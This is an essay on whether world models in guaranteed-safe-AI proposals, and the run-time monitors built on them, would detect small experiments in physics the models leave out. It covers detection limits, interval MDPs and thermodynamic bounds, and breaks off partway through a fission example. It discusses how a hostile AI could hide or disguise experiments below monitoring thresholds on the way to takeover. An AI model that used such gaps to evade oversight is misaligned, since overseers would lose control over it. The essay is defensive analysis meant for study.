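# The smallest experiment a coarse-grained world model can register

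## The argument that dangerous experiments would show up in the model

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee about their behaviour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that the current practice of testing systems can miss serious failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day.

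The guarantee has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to the AI system's actions. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. Suppose the system is a robot that fetches chemicals in a warehouse. For every command the robot might send to its motors, the world model gives the range of things that could happen to shelves, bottles and people. The specification might require the chance of an injury to stay below one in a million per year. The verifier has to show that nothing the robot will ever do breaks that limit in the model. It may deliver a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow an estimate of that bound, provided it converges as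 computing power grows.

The proof holds only relative to the world model. If the model omits solvent vapour, the proof remains valid even when vapour ignites and burns the real warehouse. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore include in their definition the condition that the model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err towards too many possible effects rather than too few.

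That condition is hard to meet, because nobody can compute the world in full detail. A rough, unsourced calculation illustrates the scale. A room of 50 cubic metres holds about 10²⁷ molecules of air. Detailed molecular simulations advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating one second in the room takes about 10¹⁵ steps. Even at one arithmetic operation per molecule per step, far fewer than any real method needs, that second would require about 10⁴² operations. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about two million times the age of the universe to finish.

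So the model has to be coarse. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed state with a few summary quantities, as a thermometer reading stands in for an immense number of ways the molecules in a room could be moving. The resolution of the model is the smallest difference in a quantity, place or time that it distinguishes. Finer differences still exist in the world, but the model does not represent them. A physical effect with no counterpart in the model at all is unmodelled physics, and the proof does not cover it.

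### The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis

David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, had earlier devised a similar plan called the Open Agency Architecture. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) explains it, based on conversations with Dalrymple, who proofread the text. AI systems close to human level would write an enormous world model, which people would check line by line. Stakeholders would bargain over a list of outcomes to avoid. Developers would then train an AI system inside the model, verify it against the list, and let it act in the world for a limited time, perhaps a week.

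The plan depends on what Dalrymple calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis: that people can build a simulation precise enough for good behaviour inside it to ensure good behaviour outside, and efficient enough to train an AI system on. Dalrymple expected this to be one of the largest scientific projects in history, but to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

Kolly and Segerie say such a simulation would need to cover quantum chemistry, which describes how electrons bind atoms into molecules, and the levels above it. Their plan leaves out the levels beneath, nuclear reactions and particle physics, so nobody would need a unified theory of physics first. They justify this in only a few lines. They argue that an AI system that has passed the check will be very cautious, so it is unlikely to run risky physics experiments, and that the check would rule out any danger of its interfering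 with experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

A model without particle physics cannot calculate what a new accelerator experiment will produce, so any refusal has to rest on coarser information. The model can represent the accelerator as a building with magnets, staff and a power line, and leave the result of an unfamiliar experiment open. Kolly and Segerie want the model to use infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty that works with a whole set of possible worlds and scores each plan by the worst of them. Under such a rule, a plan with a wide-open outcome fails, but only if the model classifies the outcome as open. That is easier for CERN's 27-kilometre ring than for a bench in an ordinary laboratory, which may be indistinguishable from every other bench at the model's resolution.

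The plan's treatment of chemistry has the same difficulty. The world model works at several scales and adds the finer ones only where they are needed. If a robot in a room is doing a chemistry experiment, the model must include enough chemistry to exclude an explosion; if there is no experiment, it can generally ignore the microscopic level. This is sensible, and any model that is practical to run would have to do something similar. But it means that the decision to add detail depends on coarse information. A person or some part of the model has to detect the experiment before the model includes the chemistry that would reveal the danger.

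As an example of a coarse safety rule, Dalrymple suggests that you can protect people's hearing without understanding music by keeping the sound pressure below 80 decibels. The rule works because sound damages the ear only through its pressure, which the rule limits. One might still hope that any dangerous discovery in unmodelled physics would similarly require something the model tracks, such as energy, materials, computation or deliveries.

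### Four premises

Kolly and Segerie do not spell out that hope as an argument, so the version below is a reconstruction. It is broader than their hope because it covers anyone who might exploit the missing physics, including people and AI systems that have never been checked.

1. Exploiting unmodelled physics takes knowledge that nobody yet has.
2. Getting that knowledge takes experiments.
3. Experiments leave a footprint, meaning a difference in the quantities the model tracks, compared with the same world without the experiments.
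4. The model registers that footprint.

If all four premises hold, an attempt to exploit the missing physics will show up in the model while the experimenters are still finding things out. The model's makers could then leave out the fine detail and still detect trouble in time. A footprint that became visible only once a programme of experiments was complete would satisfy the wording of the argument but be of little use. The following sections test the third and fourth premises, where the question of resolution arises. This section discusses the first two, because the footprint would hardly matter without them.

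The first premise holds in fewer cases than it seems to. Physics can be missing from a model because nobody has discovered it, or because the builders knew about it and left it out to save effort. Nuclear fission could be missing for the second reason. A model that went no deeper than quantum chemistry would omit it, but physicists have published on it since 1939, so nobody would need to rediscover it. The argument from experiments gives no protection against effects like this. The model has to include them in some cruder way, such as treating certain materials as hazardous wherever they appear, without calculating what their nuclei do.

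The remaining physics is either unknown or follows known laws whose consequences nobody can yet work out. The best public argument about whether experiments are unavoidable concerns the second kind.

### Could an AI system skip the laboratory?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, has argued that a superintelligence could design self-replicating molecular-scale machines and have commercial laboratories make the first ones, with little or no trial and error. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes that so little trial and error would be enough. It argues that even a superintelligence cannot learn from data that do not exist, and that nobody has measured how the parts of such a machine would behave. According to the essay, the work would need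 good laboratories, a series of prototypes and detailed reports of how each one failed.

The essay's most useful comparison is with electronics. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board that has a good chance of working first time, because manufacturers make chips that behave very predictably when used as specified. Molecular machinery has no catalogue of similarly predictable parts. The author thinks simulation couldn't fill the gap, since the relevant equations take far too much computation to solve for large systems.

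The AI system might do its experiments in secret or pass them off as something harmless, and the author concedes that this could matter in the long run. Over shorter periods, the author replies, most of what the system needs to learn is so specific to nanomachines that unrelated experiments would not teach it. That is a good reason to think the experiments must involve the right molecules, but a much weaker reason to think anyone would notice them, because many laboratories handle unusual molecules for ordinary purposes. The author seems to have seen this, and in the discussion under the essay suggests keeping AI out of biotechnology laboratories and building a worldwide warning system around the technologies an AI takeover would probably need, so that people would notice particular experiments.

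Yudkowsky replied that the same style of reasoning would have failed badly in 2008. People told him then that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. He had claimed only that it could solve specially chosen, predictable cases. Then AlphaFold 2, which is well short of general intelligence, learned to predict the shapes of biological proteins in general. The essay's author answered that proteins are an easy case because they are built from a small set of units that stick together in predictable ways, and that knowing a protein's shape still leaves much of its function unknown.

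AlphaFold is a problem for both of them. It shows that a machine can, without any new experiments, reach results that experts had thought out of reach. But it learned from a public database of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades determining one at a time. Those experiments left their footprint years earlier, in the laboratories of people who had no intention of misusing the results. The second premise therefore needs a qualification. New knowledge requires new experiments only where no suitable archive of old ones exists. Where there is an archive, the model may register only someone reading it.

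Another participant compared the essay's position to someone in the 1500s claiming that people would never learn what the sun is made of because they could not travel there and take samples. The comparison is good, but it helps the other side more than the participant intended. Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen identified elements in the sun around 1860 by matching dark lines in sunlight to the light given off by heated substances in their laboratory. They did need an experiment, but it was a small one that used a burner and a prism.

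The same participant raised a second possibility, which is harder to answer: a design may have experimentation built in, so that the machine tries out variations as it runs and keeps what works. Engineers already cope with incomplete knowledge by adding safety margins, and a design that corrects itself would go a step further. If that is feasible, testing the design and using it would be the same event, or nearly so, and there might be no separate research phase for the model to register. Nobody in the exchange showed that such a design could work for molecular machinery, and it would still need a first version that works.

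Past attempts to build this kind of machinery favour the essay. *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023) traces the history of a collaboration that hoped to assemble diamond-like structures by placing atoms mechanically. Its theorists simulated a tool for setting down two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one set of simulations the better version of the tool failed four times out of five; a later paper reported that it succeeded every time. Experiments could not settle the matter, because the surface was so hard to image that the researchers could not have told whether they had placed the atoms. The theorists' calculations had not predicted this problem, which led the one experimental team, at the University of Nottingham, to give up on diamond after ten months.

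The same essay concludes that if a hostile AI system tried to develop such machinery, people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping it, provided they looked. A commenter in a related discussion, who runs a company trying to build molecular nanotechnology, makes the stronger claim that the research would take years and nobody could plausibly do it in secret. The commenter's first-hand knowledge lends weight to the judgement that the work needs laboratory time, but the claim about secrecy is less convincing. The essay had described research on mechanical assembly with diamond as fairly dead, but a reader pointed out that at least two private companies, perhaps three, were pursuing it. A careful search of the published literature had missed them, even though they may not have been hiding. A search of equipment orders or electricity bills might have done better, but whether such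 monitoring works needs separate evidence.

People still disagree widely about how much pure thought can achieve. In that related discussion, one participant imagined 10,000 of the ablest engineers and scientists with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but with no useful experiments and a fixed budget of 10³⁰ computer operations. The participant put the chance that they would design working nanotechnology at perhaps 40 per cent. The head of the nanotechnology company replied that they absolutely would not. Neither could point to a test that would settle the question. For matter that nobody has measured, the laboratory failures make the second premise more likely but don't prove it.

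### Where the research programme stands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has sponsored work on checking powerful AI systems against a world model. It published the first thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024, with Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that lets through what it can verify.

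The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the most advanced AI models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the programme had meant to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the second phase of its machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed and moved the effort to a broader set of tools for writing and checking mathematical models, software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections that now run over the open internet between pieces of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

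Ammann, the new director, wrote in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the programme would instead work on making society more resilient. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools and made cybersecurity its first field of application. Power grids, transport and medical devices will follow as the tools mature.

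This makes the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis less critical. A firewall has to handle messages correctly, and its makers can prove a good deal about that without a model of the biosphere. The hypothesis has not been refuted, and ARIA has not tested it at the scale the Open Agency Architecture would need. But one element of the new thesis still depends on using a model to detect what it was not built to predict. Ammann lists run-time monitoring among the programme's goals, which means comparing incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment and flagging anomalies that might affect safety. An experiment in unmodelled physics would be such an anomaly only if it changed something the monitors observe.

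## What it means for a model to register an experiment

Almost any experiment changes something in a world model if you look at enough decimal places. Whether the model registers the footprint, as the fourth premise requires, therefore depends on how large a change must be to count and how anyone would detect it. Chemists who measure faint traces of radioactivity faced much the same question in the 1960s, and the basic mathematics below comes from their work.

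### Defining the footprint

Write x for the detailed state of the world and Y for the list of quantities that the model tracks, such as the electricity each building uses per hour or the weight of each chemical shipped per month. A map π turns every detailed state into its list, so that Y = π(x). The footprint δ of an experiment is the change it makes to the expected list:

δ = E[Y with the experiment] − E[Y without the experiment]

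E is the average over everything that might happen. Y is a list, so δ is also a list. For an instrument that draws 100 watts (W), δ has an entry of 100 W under the building's electricity for the hours the instrument runs, perhaps a small entry under deliveries, and zero nearly everywhere else.

The definition uses averages because the world is chaotic. Switching on a lamp stirs the air, which may change the weather some weeks later. But nobody could predict whether the change would bring more rain or less, so the expected rainfall stays the same and the lamp has no footprint there.

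Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed something close to this for a different purpose, which was to design AI systems that do their task and otherwise change the world very little. Their method describes the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treats two worlds as the same if every quantity matches. The AI system is then penalized according to how much the probabilities of these coarse worlds differ between the system being on and being off. The list can include the whole county's electricity use, provided the system's share is "lost in the noise", but not the system's own use, because then merely running would count as an impact. Losing small effects in the noise suited Armstrong and Levinstein, but anyone looking for an experiment wants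 its effect to show up in the listed quantities.

Their measure compares whole probability distributions, while δ compares only averages. An experiment that made a building's load more erratic without changing its mean would therefore have no footprint in the load. It would have one if the model also tracked the square of the load, which is easy to add if someone thinks of it.

Choosing the baseline is harder. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this field, notes that the main intuitive candidates for the "default world" all have shortcomings. Armstrong and Levinstein could define theirs precisely because the signal that turns on their AI system passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. Their baseline is the world where the gas blocks the signal. Nobody can attach such a switch to every laboratory bench. The instrument's electricity footprint is 100 W if the bench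 would otherwise have stood empty, but close to zero if another project would have used a similar instrument there, even though the experiment takes place in both cases.

### Represented, distinguishable, detected

"Registered" can mean three things. An experiment is represented if it changes the model's state, distinguishable if the change exceeds the model's uncertainty, and detected if sensors reveal it at stated error rates.

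If a model tracks only mass and a chemist swaps a sample for a different compound of the same mass, the swap has a footprint of zero and the model does not represent it.

When the chemist switches on the 100 W instrument, a model that stores each building's hourly load as a number represents the instrument, because the number changes. But if the load normally differs from the forecast by about 2 kilowatts (kW), one hour's load isn't enough to distinguish the instrument from normal variation. A model that sorts loads into bands 5 kW wide would do even worse, because an extra 100 W would move a reading into the next band only about one time in fifty.

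A 10 kW furnace is five times the normal variation, so it is distinguishable, but it may still go undetected. If the only meter serves a whole campus whose load varies by 50 kW, an hour's reading will not reveal the furnace, whereas a reading from a meter on the building itself will.

Which sense of "register" matters depends on who runs the experiment. An AI system that has to submit its plans to a verifier describes the experiment before it happens, so it may be enough that the model can represent it. People, and AI systems that nobody checks, submit no plans, so the monitors have to detect their experiments.

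### The detection limit

In 1968 Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards, found that his colleagues did not agree on what a detection limit was. *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account of Currie's work by NIST, the bureau's successor, describes how he applied eight published methods for calculating the limit to one simple measurement, a radioactive source counted for ten minutes. The resulting limits differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. A claim that a world model "would register" some experiment is at least as ambiguous until someone specifies error rates for it.

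A model can register an experiment that isn't there, which is a false alarm, or miss one that is. A radiochemistry manual from the EPA (2015), the US environmental regulator, traces this approach to detection back to at least 1962 and says it still confuses radiochemists and project managers.

Suppose the monitors take n independent readings of a quantity that varies around a known baseline with noise of standard deviation σ. Averaging the readings reduces the standard deviation of the noise to σ/√n.

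To limit false alarms, they raise the alarm only when the average exceeds the baseline by z₁ × σ/√n. The multiplier z₁ comes from the bell curve and is 1.645 for a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. When the experiment is running, the average scatters around δ instead of zero. To limit misses, δ has to lie above the alarm threshold by a further z₂ × σ/√n, where z₂ is the multiplier for the miss rate. So the smallest footprint that they will detect at these rates is (z₁ + z₂) × σ/√n. Solving for the number of readings gives

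n = ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / δ)²

With one reading and a 5 per cent chance each of a false alarm and a miss, the smallest detectable footprint is 3.29σ. This is Currie's detection limit for a well-known baseline, and it has since become the internationally accepted one, according to *Limits of Detection and Quantification in Analytical Chemistry* (2019). Currie distinguished it from the alarm threshold, which is 1.645σ, and from the 10σ a signal must reach before its size can be measured to within 10 per cent. People often quote the threshold as though it were the detection limit, but a signal exactly as large as the threshold goes unnoticed half the time, as Currie points out in *Lower Limit of Detection*, a 1984 manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

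The formula contains the square of σ/δ. Halving the footprint, or doubling the noise, therefore quadruples the number of readings.

### A 100-watt instrument in a building

This calculation is original and uses round, invented numbers. The 100 W instrument runs continuously in a building whose hourly load varies by 2 kW, so σ/δ is 20. Detecting it at 5 per cent error rates requires (3.29 × 20)², or about 4,330, independent readings, which take 180 days to collect at one an hour.

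Suppose a coarser model keeps only the total for 1,000 such buildings. If their loads vary independently, the noise in the total is √1,000 (about 32) times larger, while the footprint is still 100 W. The number of readings needed therefore rises a thousandfold, and the wait becomes about 490 years. The table shows how these results change with the assumptions.

| Situation | Hourly readings needed | Time |
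|---|---|---|
| One building, baseline known, independent readings | 4,330 | 180 days |
| The same, but the monitors must first measure the baseline | 8,660 without the instrument and 8,660 with it | about 2 years |
| One building, each hour's deviation correlated 0.9 with the last | 82,000 | 9.4 years |
| Total for 1,000 buildings that vary independently | 4.33 million | 490 years |
| Total for 1,000 buildings with a correlation of 0.01 between any two | 48 million | 5,400 years |

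The second row corresponds to Currie's paired observations, for which the detection limit rises from 3.29σ to 4.65σ. This case is probably more realistic, because few building managers know their average load to within a fraction of a per cent before they start.

The third row shows the case where the readings are not independent. If a cold spell keeps the heating on all week, 168 hourly readings contain far fewer than 168 separate pieces of evidence. When the correlation between one hour and the next is r, and shrinks by the same factor with each further hour, the number of readings needed is multiplied by (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 19 when r is 0.9. With slower drifts, such as ageing equipment or gradually rising staff numbers, averaging for longer may stop helping. Currie similarly warns that the simple test runs into difficulty when the noise is not "white" (equally strong at all frequencies).

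Correlation between buildings causes a similar problem. A correlation of 0.01 is hard to notice in any two buildings, but across 1,000 of them it multiplies the variance of the total by about 11. The correlation is a problem only because the model discards the separate readings. If the model keeps them, the correlation helps, because the monitors can use the other 999 buildings to estimate the effect of the weather and subtract it from the reading for the building they are interested in.

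This assumes that the instrument keeps running. An experiment that lasts a week provides at most 168 readings, which would let the monitors detect a footprint of about 510 W or more in this building. Someone who knew what pattern to look for, such as an instrument that switches on every ten minutes, could do better than a plain average. A 5 per cent false alarm rate is tolerable for one building, but it produces about 50 false alarms every time the monitors check all 1,000.

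### When the baseline is ambiguous

Noise is the more manageable kind of uncertainty, because observing for longer reduces it. Suppose instead that the model's makers know only that the average load without the experiment lies within w of their best estimate b, and have no grounds for calling any value in that range more likely than another. The range from b − w to b + w is an ambiguity interval.

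If the monitors collect readings for so long that the noise averages away completely, their average settles somewhere between b − w and b + w without the experiment, or between b − w + δ and b + w + δ with it. If δ is smaller than 2w, these ranges overlap, and a result in the overlap fits a high baseline with no experiment just as well as a low baseline with an experiment.

To rule out false alarms, the monitors have to set their threshold at b + w. If the true baseline is b − w, the experiment crosses that threshold only when δ exceeds 2w, so no amount of averaging guarantees detection of a footprint below 2w. The monitors might still catch a smaller one if the baseline lies near the top of its range, but nobody can put a probability on that without knowing something about how the baseline is distributed within the interval.

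Currie derived the same result for radiation measurements. Where the analyst can put only a bound on a systematic error, the detection limit gains a term of twice that bound. Combined with the formula for n readings, the smallest footprint with guaranteed detection is

2w + (z₁ + z₂) × σ/√n

More readings shrink the second term and leave the first alone.

Suppose the example building uses 40 kW on average and its managers know this to within 1 per cent, or 400 W. The floor is then 800 W, eight times the instrument's 100 W footprint. To guarantee finding 100 W, even with unlimited time, the managers would have to know the baseline to within 50 W, or one part in 800. Currie suggests that chemists with no better estimate allow 5 per cent for systematic error in the blank, the reading with no sample present. The same allowance for this building would raise the floor to 4 kW.

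If the unknown offset is constant, monitors can cancel it by subtracting readings taken before the instrument arrived from readings taken after. That brings them back to the two years in the table. But the comparison works only if nothing else about the building changes by a similar amount in those two years, and one new tenant or a replaced boiler would be enough to spoil it.

### Interval models

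The world models that guaranteed safe AI requires are likely to contain ambiguity intervals by design. Dalrymple (davidad) writes on LessWrong that formally verifying a real system involves coarse-graining a continuous range of states into a finite number, and gives "interval MDP abstraction" as the key phrase for doing this soundly.

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states and actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of moving to every state next. An interval MDP gives a lower and an upper limit for each of those probabilities. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) sets out the condition that, for each state and action, the lower limits must add up to at most one and the upper limits to at least one, so that some set of probabilities that add up to one fits between them.

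The finite model uses intervals because each of its states is a cell containing many detailed states, which do not all behave alike. A pendulum near the left edge of a cell is a little less likely to swing into the cell on the right than one near the right edge. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds such models from simulated runs. Their pendulum example uses a 200 by 200 grid of angle and speed, or 40,000 cells. The tool samples starting points in each cell and records where the pendulum goes next under each control input.

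The samples cannot cover every starting point, so Badings and colleagues assume that two nearby starts can end up only a certain distance apart. They draw a box around each landing point, large enough to include where every other start in the cell would land under the same random disturbance. Boxes wholly inside a target cell count towards the lower limit on the probability of reaching it, and any box that touches the cell counts towards the upper limit. The tool then lowers the lower limit and raises the upper one to allow for the finite sample.

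The tool evaluates a plan against the worst probabilities the limits allow, and these probabilities may differ at every step. Badings and colleagues prove that, with a confidence the user sets in advance, the real system succeeds at least as often as in this worst case. The proof requires the model to be sound. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) defines a model as sound if, for every detailed state in a cell and every action, the true probabilities lie within the set the model allows.

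Soundness is easier to achieve with wide intervals. Dalrymple accepts that sound bounds may turn out too loose to justify trusting a plan, and replies that the plan would then fail its check and the AI system would stay in its box. That is a reasonable answer when the model is used to judge plans, but loose bounds can also keep the model from registering an experiment. Suppose ordinary activity gives a 3 per cent chance of some transition, an experiment raises it to 4 per cent, and the model allows anything from 2 to 5 per cent. The safety proof covers both cases, but even perfect records over unlimited time would agree with the model, so the experiment would not register. A before-and-after comparison is also unavailable, because the adversary can choose afresh at every step and the model no longer assumes that the offset stays constant.

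Gracia and Lahijanian give an example of how much an interval MDP can allow. In their system, random disturbances fall into five equally likely groups, one of which always carries the system from its starting cell into cell 5 or cell 6, so the system must land in one of those two cells at least a fifth of the time. But an interval MDP limits each cell's probability separately, and here all the lower limits are zero, so the model also allows the system never to enter either cell. A real change that blocked both cells completely would therefore still fit the model. Gracia and Lahijanian tighten the model by also bounding the probability of landing in sets of cells. These bounds would help with detection too, but would take more memory or computing time.

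The proof by Badings and colleagues also requires that the next state depend only on the current state, the action and fresh random noise. Physics that involves some further variable breaks that requirement, and tighter intervals cannot fix this. As a safeguard, the tool treats any state outside the region it has mapped as a failure, but it identifies such states by their coordinates. It would catch a pendulum swinging too fast, but it could miss one with a hidden magnet in its base, because that pendulum's coordinates may still be within the mapped region.

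### Prediction error as an alarm

Dalrymple has suggested another way to tell that something has gone outside a model's assumptions. It comes from a scheme for protecting people from AI systems by means of "boundaries", such as the one between a person's mind and the surroundings. A boundary here is a division within an abstract causal model, not a region of space. Something pierces the boundary when it raises the abstract model's prediction error relative to that of the best model that has the same variables but allows any causal influence across the boundary. Talking to someone does not pierce the boundary, because the abstract model already includes hearing, but a noise loud enough to injure them does. Trapping them probably does too, since the model predicts that people can walk to the next street.

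Dalrymple's idea also applies to laboratories, though they were not its original subject. An unexpected experiment makes a model's predictions worse, so a rise in error could reveal it. How soon the rise can be detected depends heavily on whether the model is compared with a better one, as a second original calculation with the example building shows. The instrument raises the average squared error of the hourly forecast from 4 kW² to 4.01 kW², or by a quarter of one per cent. Monitors who tracked only the size of the errors would need about 395 years to detect that at 5 per cent error rates, because squaring discards the direction of each error, and with it most of the evidence. If they have thought of a second model that includes the instrument, they can compare the forecast with it reading by reading, which cancels most of the noise and brings the wait back to 180 days.

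The better model used for comparison has the same variables as the abstract model. If an experiment affects none of them, the better model predicts no better than the abstract one, and the error does not rise. For example, swapping one compound for another of equal mass still goes unregistered.

The monitors also need an estimate of how large the model's errors usually are. Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current estimates of the error introduced by abstraction are conservative, and often assume fixed conditions or a fully explored environment. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot that trained mainly in one corridor finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because it has no data on the forklifts there. Delgrange wants a verifier to mark such places as uncertified. Research in unfamiliar physics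 would usually be uncertified too, since a model has little data on things that nobody has done before. That mark would be accurate, but if most laboratories contain some uncertified activity, it would do little to identify the dangerous ones.

### Systems that look the same until someone acts

A summary can be adequate for prediction and still be useless for foreseeing what an action will do. *Why is abstraction useful?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a summary of some local detail is good enough for prediction if knowing the full detail would not improve predictions about things far away. The essay adds that planning requires more, because the planner may also intervene on those distant things.

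Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the difference with simulated scenes in *Physically Viable World Models*. In one, a ball rolls down a ramp towards a cup of liquid. Steel, wood and aluminium balls can look nearly identical but transfer different momentum, so scenes that open with the same picture may end with the cup upright or on its side. In another, a robot pours liquid from one glass into a second with the same motion each time. Water flows quickly, but a liquid as thick as honey leaves the second glass underfilled.

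They then tested AI models on scenes like these. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since superseded, still images and asked it to predict what would happen. With little context, it sometimes predicted that the ball would miss the target. When the prompt specified an aluminium ball and a collision, it generally named the right physical effects, but its predictions of the outcome remained unreliable. One wall of jelly toppled because the ball struck it low down, but the model often predicted that the wall would slide or deform. Newer models will no doubt make fewer of these mistakes, but better image analysis cannot prevent them all when the image doesn't show the ball's mass.

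Thorpe and colleagues allow that full access to the system's state, strong prior knowledge or the right interventions may reveal hidden properties. In their pouring example, the robot first makes a standard test pour. It estimates the viscosity from how fast the second glass fills, how much liquid stays behind and how much spills, then chooses the motion that will deliver half a glass.

That test pour is an experiment, and it poses a difficulty for the argument that experiments show up in the model. Before the pour, the watery world and the syrupy one match on every tracked quantity. Afterwards the robot can tell them apart, but a coarse model that tracks only the room's electricity and deliveries shows at most a slight increase in load from the robot's motors. The size of that increase depends on the motors, not on how much the robot learned. If the knowledge makes a new action possible,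 that action may be the first event to make the two worlds differ in anything the model tracks. Monitors could find the difference sooner by running their own test. For a laboratory, the nearest equivalent would be an inspection, in which someone looks at the bench and asks what it is for.

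## How small an experiment can be

The robot in the pouring example used a little motor power to learn about the liquid. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to gain information, so it might also limit how small an experiment's footprint can be.

### The thermodynamic floor

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit from a memory takes at least k × T × ln 2 of work. T is the absolute temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The bound follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing a bit puts the memory into a standard state, say 0, whatever it held before, so two possible states become one and the memory's entropy falls. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so the memory gives off heat.

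Landauer's bound is about getting rid of information, whereas an experiment gains it. Leo Szilard, who analysed the problem in the 1920s, thought that measurement itself must have a cost in entropy, as the review *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) recounts. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, showed how the two costs are connected:

W(measuring) + W(erasing) ≥ k × T × I

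W is the work done on the memory, and I is the information the memory gains about the measured object, in units where one bit equals ln 2, or about 0.693. The proof is rigorous for classical systems but needs an extra assumption for quantum ones.

Their example of a memory is a partitioned box holding a single particle, which represents 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. If the compartments are equal, recording a reading can take no work, and resetting the box takes k × T × ln 2. If the left compartment is four times the size of the right one, resetting takes no work on average, but recording takes k × T × ln 2. A designer can shift this work from one step to the other but can't remove it from the total. Measurement alone therefore has no minimum work requirement, and a laboratory that keeps all its readings can put off erasure for as long as it has blank memory.

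An experiment that gained a trillion bits and later erased them would have to use only about 3 nanojoules of energy. An instrument drawing 100 watts (W) uses that much in 30 picoseconds. Thermodynamics therefore supports the third premise, that experiments leave a footprint, but the footprint it guarantees is too small for monitors to use, so any useful limit has to come from what real instruments need.

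### Weighing gold spheres by their gravity

Real instruments need far more than the minimum. In *Measurement of Gravitational Coupling between Millimeter-Sized Masses*, Westphal, Hepach and colleagues (2020) measured the gravitational pull of a 92-milligram gold sphere, to their knowledge the smallest single object whose gravity anyone had measured. They fixed a similar sphere to one end of a 4-centimetre glass rod, with a third at the other end as a counterweight, and hung the rod in a vacuum from a silica fibre about 4 micrometres thick. They moved the first sphere back and forth by about 3 millimetres, once every 79 seconds, and measured how far the rod turned by reflecting a laser beam off a mirror under it. When the centres of the first two spheres are 2.5 millimetres apart, the pull between them is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ newtons.

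The experimenters collected 350 hours of data over three weeks. The laser beam had a power of 1.8 milliwatts, and a converter turned the signal into 12-bit numbers at least 250 times a second. An original calculation from these figures puts the light energy at about 2,300 J and the data from one channel at about 4 billion bits. Landauer's floor for that many bits is 12 picojoules, so the light alone took about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much energy. Nearly all the bits recorded noise. The experimenters wanted the strength of gravity, which they obtained with a statistical uncertainty of 1 per cent, and a number that precise takes about seven bits to write down.

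Apart from the laser, most of the apparatus kept other forces away from the test sphere: a vacuum chamber, a metal shield between the spheres, ionized nitrogen to remove stray charge, and rubber feet against vibration. A person standing 2.5 metres away pulls on the test sphere as hard as the gold sphere did, and so does a Vienna tram 50 metres from the building. But the counterweight cancels most of the effect of such distant objects. The noise was up to ten times worse by day, so the team got its best data between midnight and 5 a.m. They ran the experiment over Christmas 2019, when the city was quiet.

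Westphal and colleagues could measure so weak a force in a city because they chose the frequency at which the source moved and looked for a response at that frequency and at twice it. They also estimated the noise as they went and gave more weight to the quiet hours. Someone monitoring a building's electricity meter may struggle to find a 100 W instrument because they don't know the pattern or timing of its use and can't control how much power the other tenants use.

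The apparatus as a whole would be easier to detect than its light beam. Suppose, as a guess, that the pumps, laser and computers drew 500 W. Under the ideal conditions of the earlier example building, the monitors would detect this, because three weeks of hourly readings would reveal a steady load as small as about 290 W. If each hour's deviation were correlated 0.9 with the last, the smallest detectable load would rise to about 1,300 W, and they would miss the apparatus. Even if they detected it, they could not distinguish it from an electric heater drawing 500 W.

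This kind of apparatus is relevant to physics that a world model might lack. Westphal and colleagues suggest that miniature gravity experiments could test for extra dimensions and for new fields that theorists have proposed in connection with dark energy. For this they want better pendulums, quieter sites and even smaller masses, and they don't expect to need larger equipment.

### Fission and graphene on the bench

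Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Their neutrons came from a mixture of radium and beryllium. Radium emits alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of the beryllium, so the source needed no electricity.

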